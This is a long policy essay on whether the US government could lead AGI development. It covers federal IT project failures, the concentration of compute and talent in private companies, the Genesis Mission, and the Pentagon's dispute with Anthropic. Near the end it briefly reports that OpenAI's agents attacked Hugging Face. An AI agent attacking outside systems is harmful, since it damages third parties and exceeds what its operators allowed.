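A government usually has to describe a system and get funding for it years before anyone can use it. It then learns more, the law changes, or a new minister wants something else. SAIC and CGI Federal were building software while their customers were still deciding what it should do. The NHS had the opposite problem, because the health department settled on a national design early and hospitals could not adapt it enough.

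A good technical manager inside the agency can limit the damage by refusing late changes and noticing when a contractor is bluffing. The most consistent pattern in the audits is that CMS and the FBI lacked such a manager during their failures and had one during their recoveries. This fits the earlier success of Apollo and the Space Shuttle, where NASA employed people who could judge the contractors' work.

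Federal budgets and hiring rules make it hard to build that kind of expertise. CMS could not sign contracts until it knew how much Congress would provide, and in mid-2012 it still expected a large budget shortfall. The agency's staff shrank by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2014, partly because of a hiring freeze. Of 45 senior posts in the division that set policy for the website, 30 were vacant at some point. Pay limits also make hiring harder, because most experienced software managers earn more in the private sector than the civil service can offer.

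Reluctance to report trouble is still common. Federal agencies publish a risk rating for each major IT project. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sometimes checks those ratings against the agencies' own documents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* describes the latest check, in October 2026. A similar 2016 check, also reported by ExecutiveGov, covered more projects.

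| GAO's assessment compared with the agency's rating | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More risk | 60 | 24 |
| Same risk | 22 | 27 |
| Less risk | 13 | 2 |
| Projects checked | 95 | 53 |

The ratings matched more often in 2026, but nearly all the wrong ones were too optimistic. Random mistakes would be too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. Deliberate concealment could explain the pattern, but so could late updates, because agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings on time and an old rating can miss new problems. The health department, which had overseen HealthCare.gov, was late with all nine of its ratings in the sample. In April 2026 the White House budget office said it would close the public website that carries the ratings. It plans a replacement, but MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that the office has given no date.

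But auditors rarely check whether successful projects had the same faults, which weakens their lists of causes. CMS had also acted as its own integrator for Medicare's prescription-drug programme in 2006. Its website opened three weeks late and had problems at first, but the programme worked. A missing integrator therefore makes failure on a large project more likely, but not certain.

### The repair teams and what became of them

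GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) gives the latest government-wide count of unfinished reforms. GAO had made 1,881 recommendations on managing IT since 2010, and as of January 2025 agencies had not carried out 463 of them, about a quarter. They had also not carried out 32 of the 69 that GAO considered most important.

Newer counts cover single departments and include cybersecurity, so they can't be added to that total. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) lists 95 open recommendations for the State Department's chief information officer as of January 2026, and GAO counted 38 at Veterans Affairs. Veterans Affairs also has one of the longest-running troubled projects, the modernization of its health records. Three attempts failed between 2001 and 2018, and in 2023 the department halted the rollout of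 a fourth system because of widespread concerns. GAO reported that the department planned to resume the rollout in 2026.

The HealthCare.gov repair led the Obama administration to keep engineers like these in government. In 2014 it created two groups to help other agencies buy and build software. The US Digital Service was in the White House, led by a former Google engineer who had helped with the repair, and 18F was in the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. Both recruited people from technology companies, often for a few years at a time.

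On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which set out to cut spending and staff. In February the new management dismissed about 40 of the original employees, and 21 others resigned together in protest. The government closed 18F on 1 March, cutting about 90 jobs. In November the head of the federal personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a central organization.

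*Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO could not determine how much access DOGE staff had been given to computer systems at six agencies, because agencies withheld records. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all.

In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which was to recruit about 1,000 technologists for roughly two years each. The government can evidently start such teams quickly, but a new administration can close them just as quickly. A project to build AGI might need its experts to stay through an election.

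### Which of these problems would an AI laboratory have?

A new AI laboratory would not have to maintain old systems or serve every citizen, which are heavy burdens elsewhere in government. GAO estimates that about 80 percent of federal IT spending goes to running existing systems. The Pentagon's 18 main business systems are 18 years old on average, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs*.

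Changing requirements would probably do less harm too. Researchers test ideas on small models before they commit to a large one, which is closer to Sentinel's two-week cycles than to the 2001 plan for the Virtual Case File. They can also adjust much of a model's behaviour after the main training run, so a late request from the White House would not necessarily force them to start again. Changing the chips or the training data halfway through a run would be more disruptive.

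Purchasing rules are a more serious obstacle, because training a frontier model takes a very large amount of computing power. The Pentagon's attempt to buy cloud computing shows how long such a purchase can take. It announced a single contract worth up to $10 billion, known as JEDI, and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than five years after it started planning. A company can sign a contract for the same computing power as soon as it agrees on a price with the supplier.

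Slow hiring would also hurt a government project. The federal government takes about 100 days on average to fill a post, nearly as long as METR's doubling time. The government can avoid some hiring and pay rules, though. The office that began the HealthCare.gov project had special authority to hire people directly. Lawrence Livermore has a private operator, so most of its scientists are not civil servants and ordinary federal pay limits do not apply to them.

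A government that took over a leading AI company could avoid the problem of a missing integrator by keeping the company's management, which already controls its data, code and computers. A consortium of former rivals would have to create a single management, and its members would use different software and methods, each with reasons to prefer its own. Unless one person could overrule them all, the project might come to resemble HealthCare.gov in 2012.

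The lack of a capable manager on the government's side matters most. CMS had full authority over HealthCare.gov and could have postponed the launch, but its leaders did not understand how badly the project was going. An official who could legally halt a training run would be in the same position if he could not interpret the test results or depended on people afraid to report bad ones. Such a project could still meet the two-part standard, but the company's engineers would in practice make the decisions.

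That might not stop a government from being first. If the company's engineers are good, a weak official who leaves them alone may do little harm to the schedule. The Virtual Case File suggests that an active but poorly informed customer does more harm, since the FBI kept changing the requirements and the dates. The passive official could be worse for safety, though, because he or she would be less likely to stop a dangerous run.

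Emergency powers would help with purchasing and hiring. In the weeks after HealthCare.gov failed, CMS chose Accenture as its new main contractor without a full competition, and the company started work in January 2014. A law such as the Defense Production Act could speed up chip supply and contracting even more. But CMS skipped full competition only after the failure had become national news, and the FBI's experience after September 2001 shows that urgency and extra money can make a badly managed project worse.

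All three of the large failures had outside contractors. Hiring a contractor brings in engineers without the civil-service rules, but the government still has to judge their work. The audits are therefore strong evidence against a new public laboratory that officials set up in a hurry, and weaker evidence against the takeover of a company whose managers stay in place.

Time pressure may be the greatest difference between these cases and a race to AGI. The FBI needed eleven years and two contractors to get its case system. It could fail once and try again because no company was competing to build that system first.

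## Who holds the computing power, money and staff today

Companies already have the best models. To catch up, a government that decided to build AGI now would need a very large number of AI chips, the money to buy and run them, and researchers who know how to train a frontier model. Companies have far more of all three. A government could take some of these by law, but chips would be much easier to take than researchers' expertise.

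### How public machines fell behind

In 2019 the most powerful computer for AI was the US government's Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had nearly 28,000 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus had 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a machine had to be on one campus, use AI chips and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The share of total performance owned by companies rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Joint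 projects made up the rest.

The best company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year, while the best public ones became 1.9 times as powerful. The gap therefore widens about 1.4 times a year, and over five years it grows by a factor of

(2.7 / 1.9)^5 ≈ 5.8.

If a company and a government started with equally powerful machines, the company's best machine would be nearly six times as powerful as the government's after five years. Both growth rates are uncertain, and their ranges allow for a factor anywhere between about 2 and 20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and helped collect the data, finds that total computing power also grew faster in companies, by a factor of 2.7 a year compared with 1.8 in public bodies.

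The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so one more large machine could shift the shares noticeably. The missing machines probably belong mostly to companies, because governments publish more about their computers. For example, Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. The true private share in 2025 may therefore have been higher than 80 percent. The dataset would also miss a secret government machine, but that machine would have to be enormous to change the overall result.

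El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is the largest public machine in the data. In March 2025 it had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, compared with an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. The table gives performance in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same top speed.

| Machine | Owner | Date | AI chips | H100 equivalents |
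|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | US Energy Department | Leader in 2019 | 28,000 | 3,500 |
| El Capitan | US Energy Department | Running in March 2025 | 45,000 | About 44,000 |
| Colossus | xAI | Running in March 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Solstice | US Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | Announced in October 2025 | 100,000 | About 250,000 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | Target for 2026 | 550,000 | About 1.4 million |

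The target for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If xAI reaches it, the machine will be about 32 times as powerful as El Capitan. The Energy Department plans to use another machine, Solstice, for the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up science with AI. Solstice would cut the lead to between five and six times, so one big public order can make up several years of lost ground. But if the power of the companies' best machine grows 2.7-fold a year, they would regain their 32-fold lead in less than two years, unless the government kept ordering new machines.

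The largest technology companies also own many such machines. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud data centres, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI rates chips by their top speed, which is only a rough guide to their usefulness, and its estimate leaves out some owners.

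### Who makes the notable models

Companies dominate the production of AI models even more than they dominate computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 "notable" models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 92 percent. Five came from companies and universities working together, one from a university alone and two from other organizations. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. None of the 20 organizations that Stanford HAI names for that year is a government agency.

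Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand. A model can qualify if it advanced the state of the art, matters historically or is highly cited. The list doesn't include every model, and a small model counts as much as a huge one. The citation rule should help universities, which publish more than companies do, but citations take years to build up. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, so the academic count for 2025 could still rise.

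The list could not include a secret government model, and it includes few public ones. Only two of the notable models of 2025 came from Europe, one from France and one from Britain, so Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus evidently did not qualify.

Universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023, according to a study cited by Pilz and colleagues. The main reason was probably cost, since few universities can rent more than a few thousand chips for long. Governments could pay for more, so the universities' decline does not show that a determined government would fail too.

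### Companies outspend the government on AI

In October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors how much they expected to spend on buildings and equipment that year. Their forecasts total between $720 billion and $740 billion, roughly $90 billion more than in January, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) gives figures for Oracle, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and two smaller cloud companies that bring the total to about $970 billion.

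Not all of this money goes to frontier AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, SpaceX builds rockets, and Meta uses many of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

For the 2025 financial year, the White House asked Congress for roughly $3 billion for civilian AI research, and the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI. The four companies together spend the sum of those requests in about two and a half days. The comparison is imperfect because research grants mostly pay for people and ideas rather than data centres, and because the federal figures are at least a year older than the companies'. Even if federal spending had tripled since then, it would be only about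 2 percent of what the four companies spend.

The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could match the four companies' spending with about a tenth of its budget. A single machine like Colossus would cost about half as much as the navy's newest type of aircraft carrier. States are therefore still richer than companies, but none has yet chosen to spend nearly as much as these companies do.

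The companies may also run short of cash. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more on capital investment than their operations generated in cash, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Google's parent company plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Shareholders were alarmed, and the market value of the big technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results.

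If investors stopped paying for expansion, a government could fund it and demand control in return. That has not happened yet. Amazon's chief executive told investors that the company could fund its plan, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

### Pay and hiring

The 2013 forum commenter expected top engineers to accept lower pay at Google than in government. Some AI researchers can now earn far more at a company. Most US civil servants on the general pay scale cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million over several years.

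Those offers went to a few star researchers. An ordinary researcher at a leading laboratory earns far less, though usually still several times a civil servant's salary once company shares are included. The government has some ways around its pay limits, such as having a private operator run Lawrence Livermore, but the new US Tech Force offered salaries of only about $150,000 to $200,000.

Britain shows that a state can hire good AI researchers for some purposes. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from leading laboratories. Its chief technology officer is Jade Leung, who predicted in her thesis that states would lose ground to firms as AI matured. The institute's staff accept lower pay partly because they want to make AI safer. That motive might draw fewer people to a national race to build AGI.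 Testing a model also takes far fewer people and chips than training one.

A secret American project would also have trouble hiring, because its staff would normally need security clearances, which usually require citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. It found that among the best of those working at American institutions, slightly more came from China than from the United States. The government could make exceptions, as it did for the European refugees who worked on the atomic bomb, but each exception would increase the risk of spying that secrecy is meant to reduce.

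Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. A new US government laboratory would therefore have to hire largely from the companies it was trying to overtake.

### What a government could take

These gaps matter less if the government can requisition what it lacks. Requisitioning chips looks fairly practical, since, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of Anthropic's is at an Amazon site in Indiana with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

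If a contract can move an entire data centre from one AI developer to another, a contract could also move one to a government. A legal order might be faster, although the owners would probably challenge it in court. The American government would have only a few owners to deal with, and the chips would already be running. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing and China about 15 percent, so other states have much less to seize.

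Taking the chips would also slow down the companies that had been renting them, so a government could gain on OpenAI or Anthropic without seizing anything from either company. This would be harder with Google, which designs its own chips and trains its models in its own data centres. The government would have to take the hardware from Google directly.

But chips may no longer be what a government lacks most. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) how the company's models had improved since 2023. He also wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations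 to train.

El Capitan could do that many in about two months. If each H100 equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the whole machine performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and

10²⁶ / (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days.

The US government has therefore owned a computer, El Capitan, with enough raw power to train one of these models since before the models existed. El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and its AMD chips would need different software from the Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips that Anthropic uses. The greater obstacle is that nobody at Livermore is known to have Anthropic's training methods.

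Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research because, besides the final training run, a laboratory needs it for thousands of experiments, for making artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains models more efficiently than its rivals. The claim is flattering to Anthropic, but he made it while arguing for rules that would cover more of the company's models.

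An outside estimate also suggests that know-how is hard to replace with hardware. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a government team whose methods were a year out of date would need about six times as much computing power as the leading company to match it, and a team two years behind would need about 36 times as much.

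Companies guard this knowledge closely. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

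Secrecy does not hold rivals back for long. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models without seeing their code. Researchers change jobs, and outsiders can learn a lot from using a finished model. A capable government team could probably close much of its gap with the leading companies in the same way, but it would first have to recruit people as good as DeepSeek's.

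Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how researchers and chips work together. If *L* is the amount of research labour and *K* the computing power available for experiments, then progress in AI software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45.

If a government seized as much computing power as the leading company has, but its team could do only a quarter of the company's research work, it would progress at about 47 percent of the company's speed. To keep up, it would need about 5.4 times the company's computing power. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but Tadepalli's main point does not depend on them: progress requires both researchers with useful ideas and chips to test them.

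The labour in this formula can come from AI as well as people. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because the company would also have given its researchers more computing power. On either estimate, AI is already doing part of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes models that increasingly help to build their successors. A government that seized a leading model and the chips to run it would need fewer human experts, and each new generation of models should further reduce the number needed.

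A government would gain much more by taking over a whole laboratory than by taking only its chips. It would get the code, the model and the records of failed experiments, which together contain much of what the researchers know. It would still need enough researchers to stay and explain the rest. They could resign, and rival companies would be eager to hire them unless the government had taken over those companies too.

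### Has anyone already built AGI?

Some people think private companies' models are already AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in October 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could handle a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody had trained them to do. In February 2026 four academics at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case in Nature. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said the next month that he thought the industry had achieved AGI, though he was answering a question about whether AI could start a billion-dollar company.

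OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit. By that test, whether a model counts as AGI could depend on how much customers would pay for it. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

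Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. AIR-10 is a lower bar, since people could still do part of the work, but no public evidence shows that any company has reached it. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That is well short of a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic research, though the two numbers measure slightly different things. Anthropic has since trained a stronger, unreleased model, which scored 6.9 points higher on the company's own index of general ability than its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. By comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5.

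## What the US government has done about advanced AI since 2024

There is no public sign that the US government has tried to build a frontier model itself since 2024. It has eagerly bought companies' models, asked the companies to accept voluntary rules, and threatened to make one of them supply its model on the military's terms. This record is some evidence of whether the government wants to be first to AGI, because a government that wanted to be first could seize chips, take over a company or start its own laboratory.

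### A call for a second Manhattan Project

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all 12 of its members voted for the report. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of thinking and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. A system would probably reach AIR-10 well before it met that definition.

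The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules that carry out the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, and the Pentagon reserves the rating for a few programmes, such as nuclear missiles. A chipmaker might therefore have to serve the AGI programme before its ordinary customers.

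Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to consist of contracts with AI companies. He said that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with industry. That is largely true. For example, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, but the army owned them, decided when work began and received the plutonium. A contract like DuPont's would meet the two-part standard for a government-led project, but an ordinary contract to buy AI services would not.

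The commission did not say which kind it wanted. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that it also gave no specific investment strategy. Critics added that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Kuiken answered that the United States should expect China to surprise it, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 seemed to prove him right about surprises, but it was weaker evidence of a race between states, because DeepSeek was a private company that few Chinese officials had noticed.

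The new administration preferred private projects. On 21 January 2025, his second day back in office, President Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The money was to come from the companies and their investors.

Congress did not create an AGI programme either. In December 2025 it passed the annual defence act, which told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must study where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, explain that senior Pentagon officials will use the committee to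 make policy on advanced AI and AGI. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and find that many of them aim to speed up the military's use of AI. The committee could recommend that the Pentagon build AGI, but none of these provisions commits the Pentagon to doing so.

More than two years have passed since the commission's recommendation, and the administration has not asked for a programme of this kind. The delay is evidence that the government has been unwilling to act, so it does not show that *A*, the time needed to authorize a response, is more than two years. The government can change its mind in a week if something frightens it.

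### What the Genesis Mission builds

The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The administration compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to help scientists. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

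Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the Genesis Mission, complained that people focus too much on the AI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he described the mission as "AI for something — for science, for engineering". He said his department asks physicists to take seriously what AI could do for physics, not to work on AI.

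By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 of the larger ones, which will share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. One team will simulate a fusion device to improve how it runs. Another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that researchers can train specialized AI on it, and a third wants to use AI to design and operate particle accelerators. The projects could all produce good science without bringing the government closer to AGI.

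The government funding is also far smaller than the roughly $2 billion a day that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

| Genesis Mission money | Amount | Time the four companies need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | About two and a half days |
| Computing, model access and other help from industry | $2.5 billion | 30 hours |
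| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 14 hours |
| Senate committee's proposed limit for the Energy Department's Genesis work, 2027 | $467.8 million | Under 6 hours |

These figures come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request and had not agreed on a 2027 budget by early December. Until they do, the Energy Department continues to spend at 2026 levels. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was making good progress but that a lack of money was limiting it.

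Some of the commitments may be worth less than they appear. The agencies could be counting research they would have paid for anyway, and a company can value donated computing at its retail price. Wider budget cuts could also cancel out the gain. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, notes that the president asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's annual budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That cut would be nearly as large as the agencies' total commitment to Genesis. According to Zhang, Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

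The Genesis Mission also depends on the companies that a government project would have to overtake. Nvidia promised $1 billion in computing and tools, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic and Google are contributing too. Companies also outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 teams to win awards. The government paid for ARPANET because big companies did not want to build it, whereas companies already have the technology that they are lending to Genesis.

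### The one large language model

Genesis does include training AI models. The American Institute of Physics noted at the launch that the platform would train "scientific foundation models", large models that researchers can adapt to many scientific tasks. The first is a language model called Genesis-Science-1, which the Energy Department is developing with Arcee, a small American company that makes open-weight models.

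According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company secured the computing power and will train the model and prepare it for release. Government scientists will choose worthwhile problems, supply data and test the model's work. Arcee expects the model to have about a trillion parameters and plans to release it openly before the end of 2026. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) invited universities, laboratories and companies to contribute to this model and later ones.

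A trillion parameters sounds like a frontier model, but the number says little about the computing behind it. Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, has about 400 billion parameters, and each piece of text passes through only about 13 billion of them. Arcee trained it on roughly 17 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for the public models,

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

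The outside estimate of the computing used for xAI's Grok 4 is nearly 400 times the figure for Trinity Large. Genesis-Science-1 will be larger than Trinity Large, but even with ten times as much computing, it would still be far behind Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Better training methods could make up some of the difference. But Arcee is aiming for a model that can repair old scientific code and recover from a failed simulation, so the model does not need to beat the best general-purpose ones.

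The model would meet half of the two-part standard. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to keep one version for years and run it on their own machines, which open weights allow. The government would therefore obtain the finished model, as would anyone else who downloaded it. But neither the department nor Arcee has published anything that gives officials the power to decide when training starts or stops. Similarly, teams on the other projects usually own their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

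One early move looked more like preparation for a weapons project. A week after Trump announced Genesis, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", AIP reports. Agencies send out such requests before they decide whether to buy anything, and many don't lead to a purchase. This one could have been the start of a classified AI programme, if one exists, or of an ordinary software purchase.

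### Buying what companies have built

For everyday work, the government has mostly used commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a site where military staff can use commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists seven companies that have since signed agreements covering the military's use of their models. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models.

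In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. The companies presumably hoped that officials would get used to the products and pay more later. Because civilian agencies can use some of the world's best models at that price, they have little reason to ask Congress for billions of dollars to train their own, which would be worse.

The Air Force's research laboratory launched its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024 as an experiment on the military's unclassified network, using language models that other organizations had trained. In 2025 the Army blocked it from Army networks over data security concerns, and the Air Force planned to retire it at the end of that year. The plan to retire it so soon suggests that armed forces, like companies, will give up in-house software once they can get a good commercial product. NIPRGPT is not evidence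 of whether the military could train a good model, because the laboratory built only the service around the model.

All this fits Jade Leung's model of a maturing technology. Leung also expected the state and the firms to come into conflict over security, which happened in early 2026.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and refused to let a supplier set further limits. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, reportedly gave the company a deadline to give way, threatening otherwise to compel it under the Defense Production Act or label it a "supply chain risk", a category meant mainly for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems.

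Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that the company was a danger to it. Anthropic kept its limits. Hegseth chose the label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

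Anthropic sued over the two designations, which the government had made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after supplying them was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

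This is the closest the government has publicly come to forcing a leading AI company to do something, and the dispute was over how the military could use a finished model. If Hegseth had carried out the first threat, the military might have got Claude on its own terms, but it would not have gained any say over when Anthropic began or ended a training run. The designation gave the government even less control, because it pushed the company's models out of military work.

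The designation did not stop Anthropic from leading the field either. In November 2026 an independent tester still ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 above every other public model. A company with many private customers can evidently survive losing the Pentagon's business, unlike a weapons maker such as Lockheed Martin. This limits how far a government can steer AI companies by threatening to stop buying from them.

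The government also treated Anthropic inconsistently. While the Pentagon was calling the company a risk, the Energy Department accepted its help with Genesis, and the White House invited its chief executive to sign a safety accord. In 2026, departments did not agree on what they wanted from AI companies, as they would need to if the government intended to take over AI development.

The appeals court's reasoning could matter more in the long run than the designation. If it is dangerous for the military to depend on a model that a private company can change, the military has a reason to hold its own models. The national laboratories gave a similar reason for wanting open weights. For now the government can get such models by downloading open ones or buying them from a company like Reflection. If the best open models fell far behind the closed ones, the government would have the same reason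 to demand a copy of a company's weights or train a model in its own laboratories.

### Rules that companies can refuse

The government briefly had a binding rule on the training of large models. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not give officials the power to halt a run. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In May 2025, his administration also dropped a Biden rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

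Congress has passed little to replace them. As of August 2026, a list of selected AI bills compiled by the law firm Steptoe (2026) showed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. The list leaves out the AI provisions in the defence act, but those mostly govern the Pentagon's own use of AI.

AI companies' cooperation with the government has therefore been mostly voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release. In August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the leading companies met officials at the White House and accepted a framework under which the government can review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework was not made public. Outsiders therefore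 cannot tell what happens if a reviewer finds something alarming.

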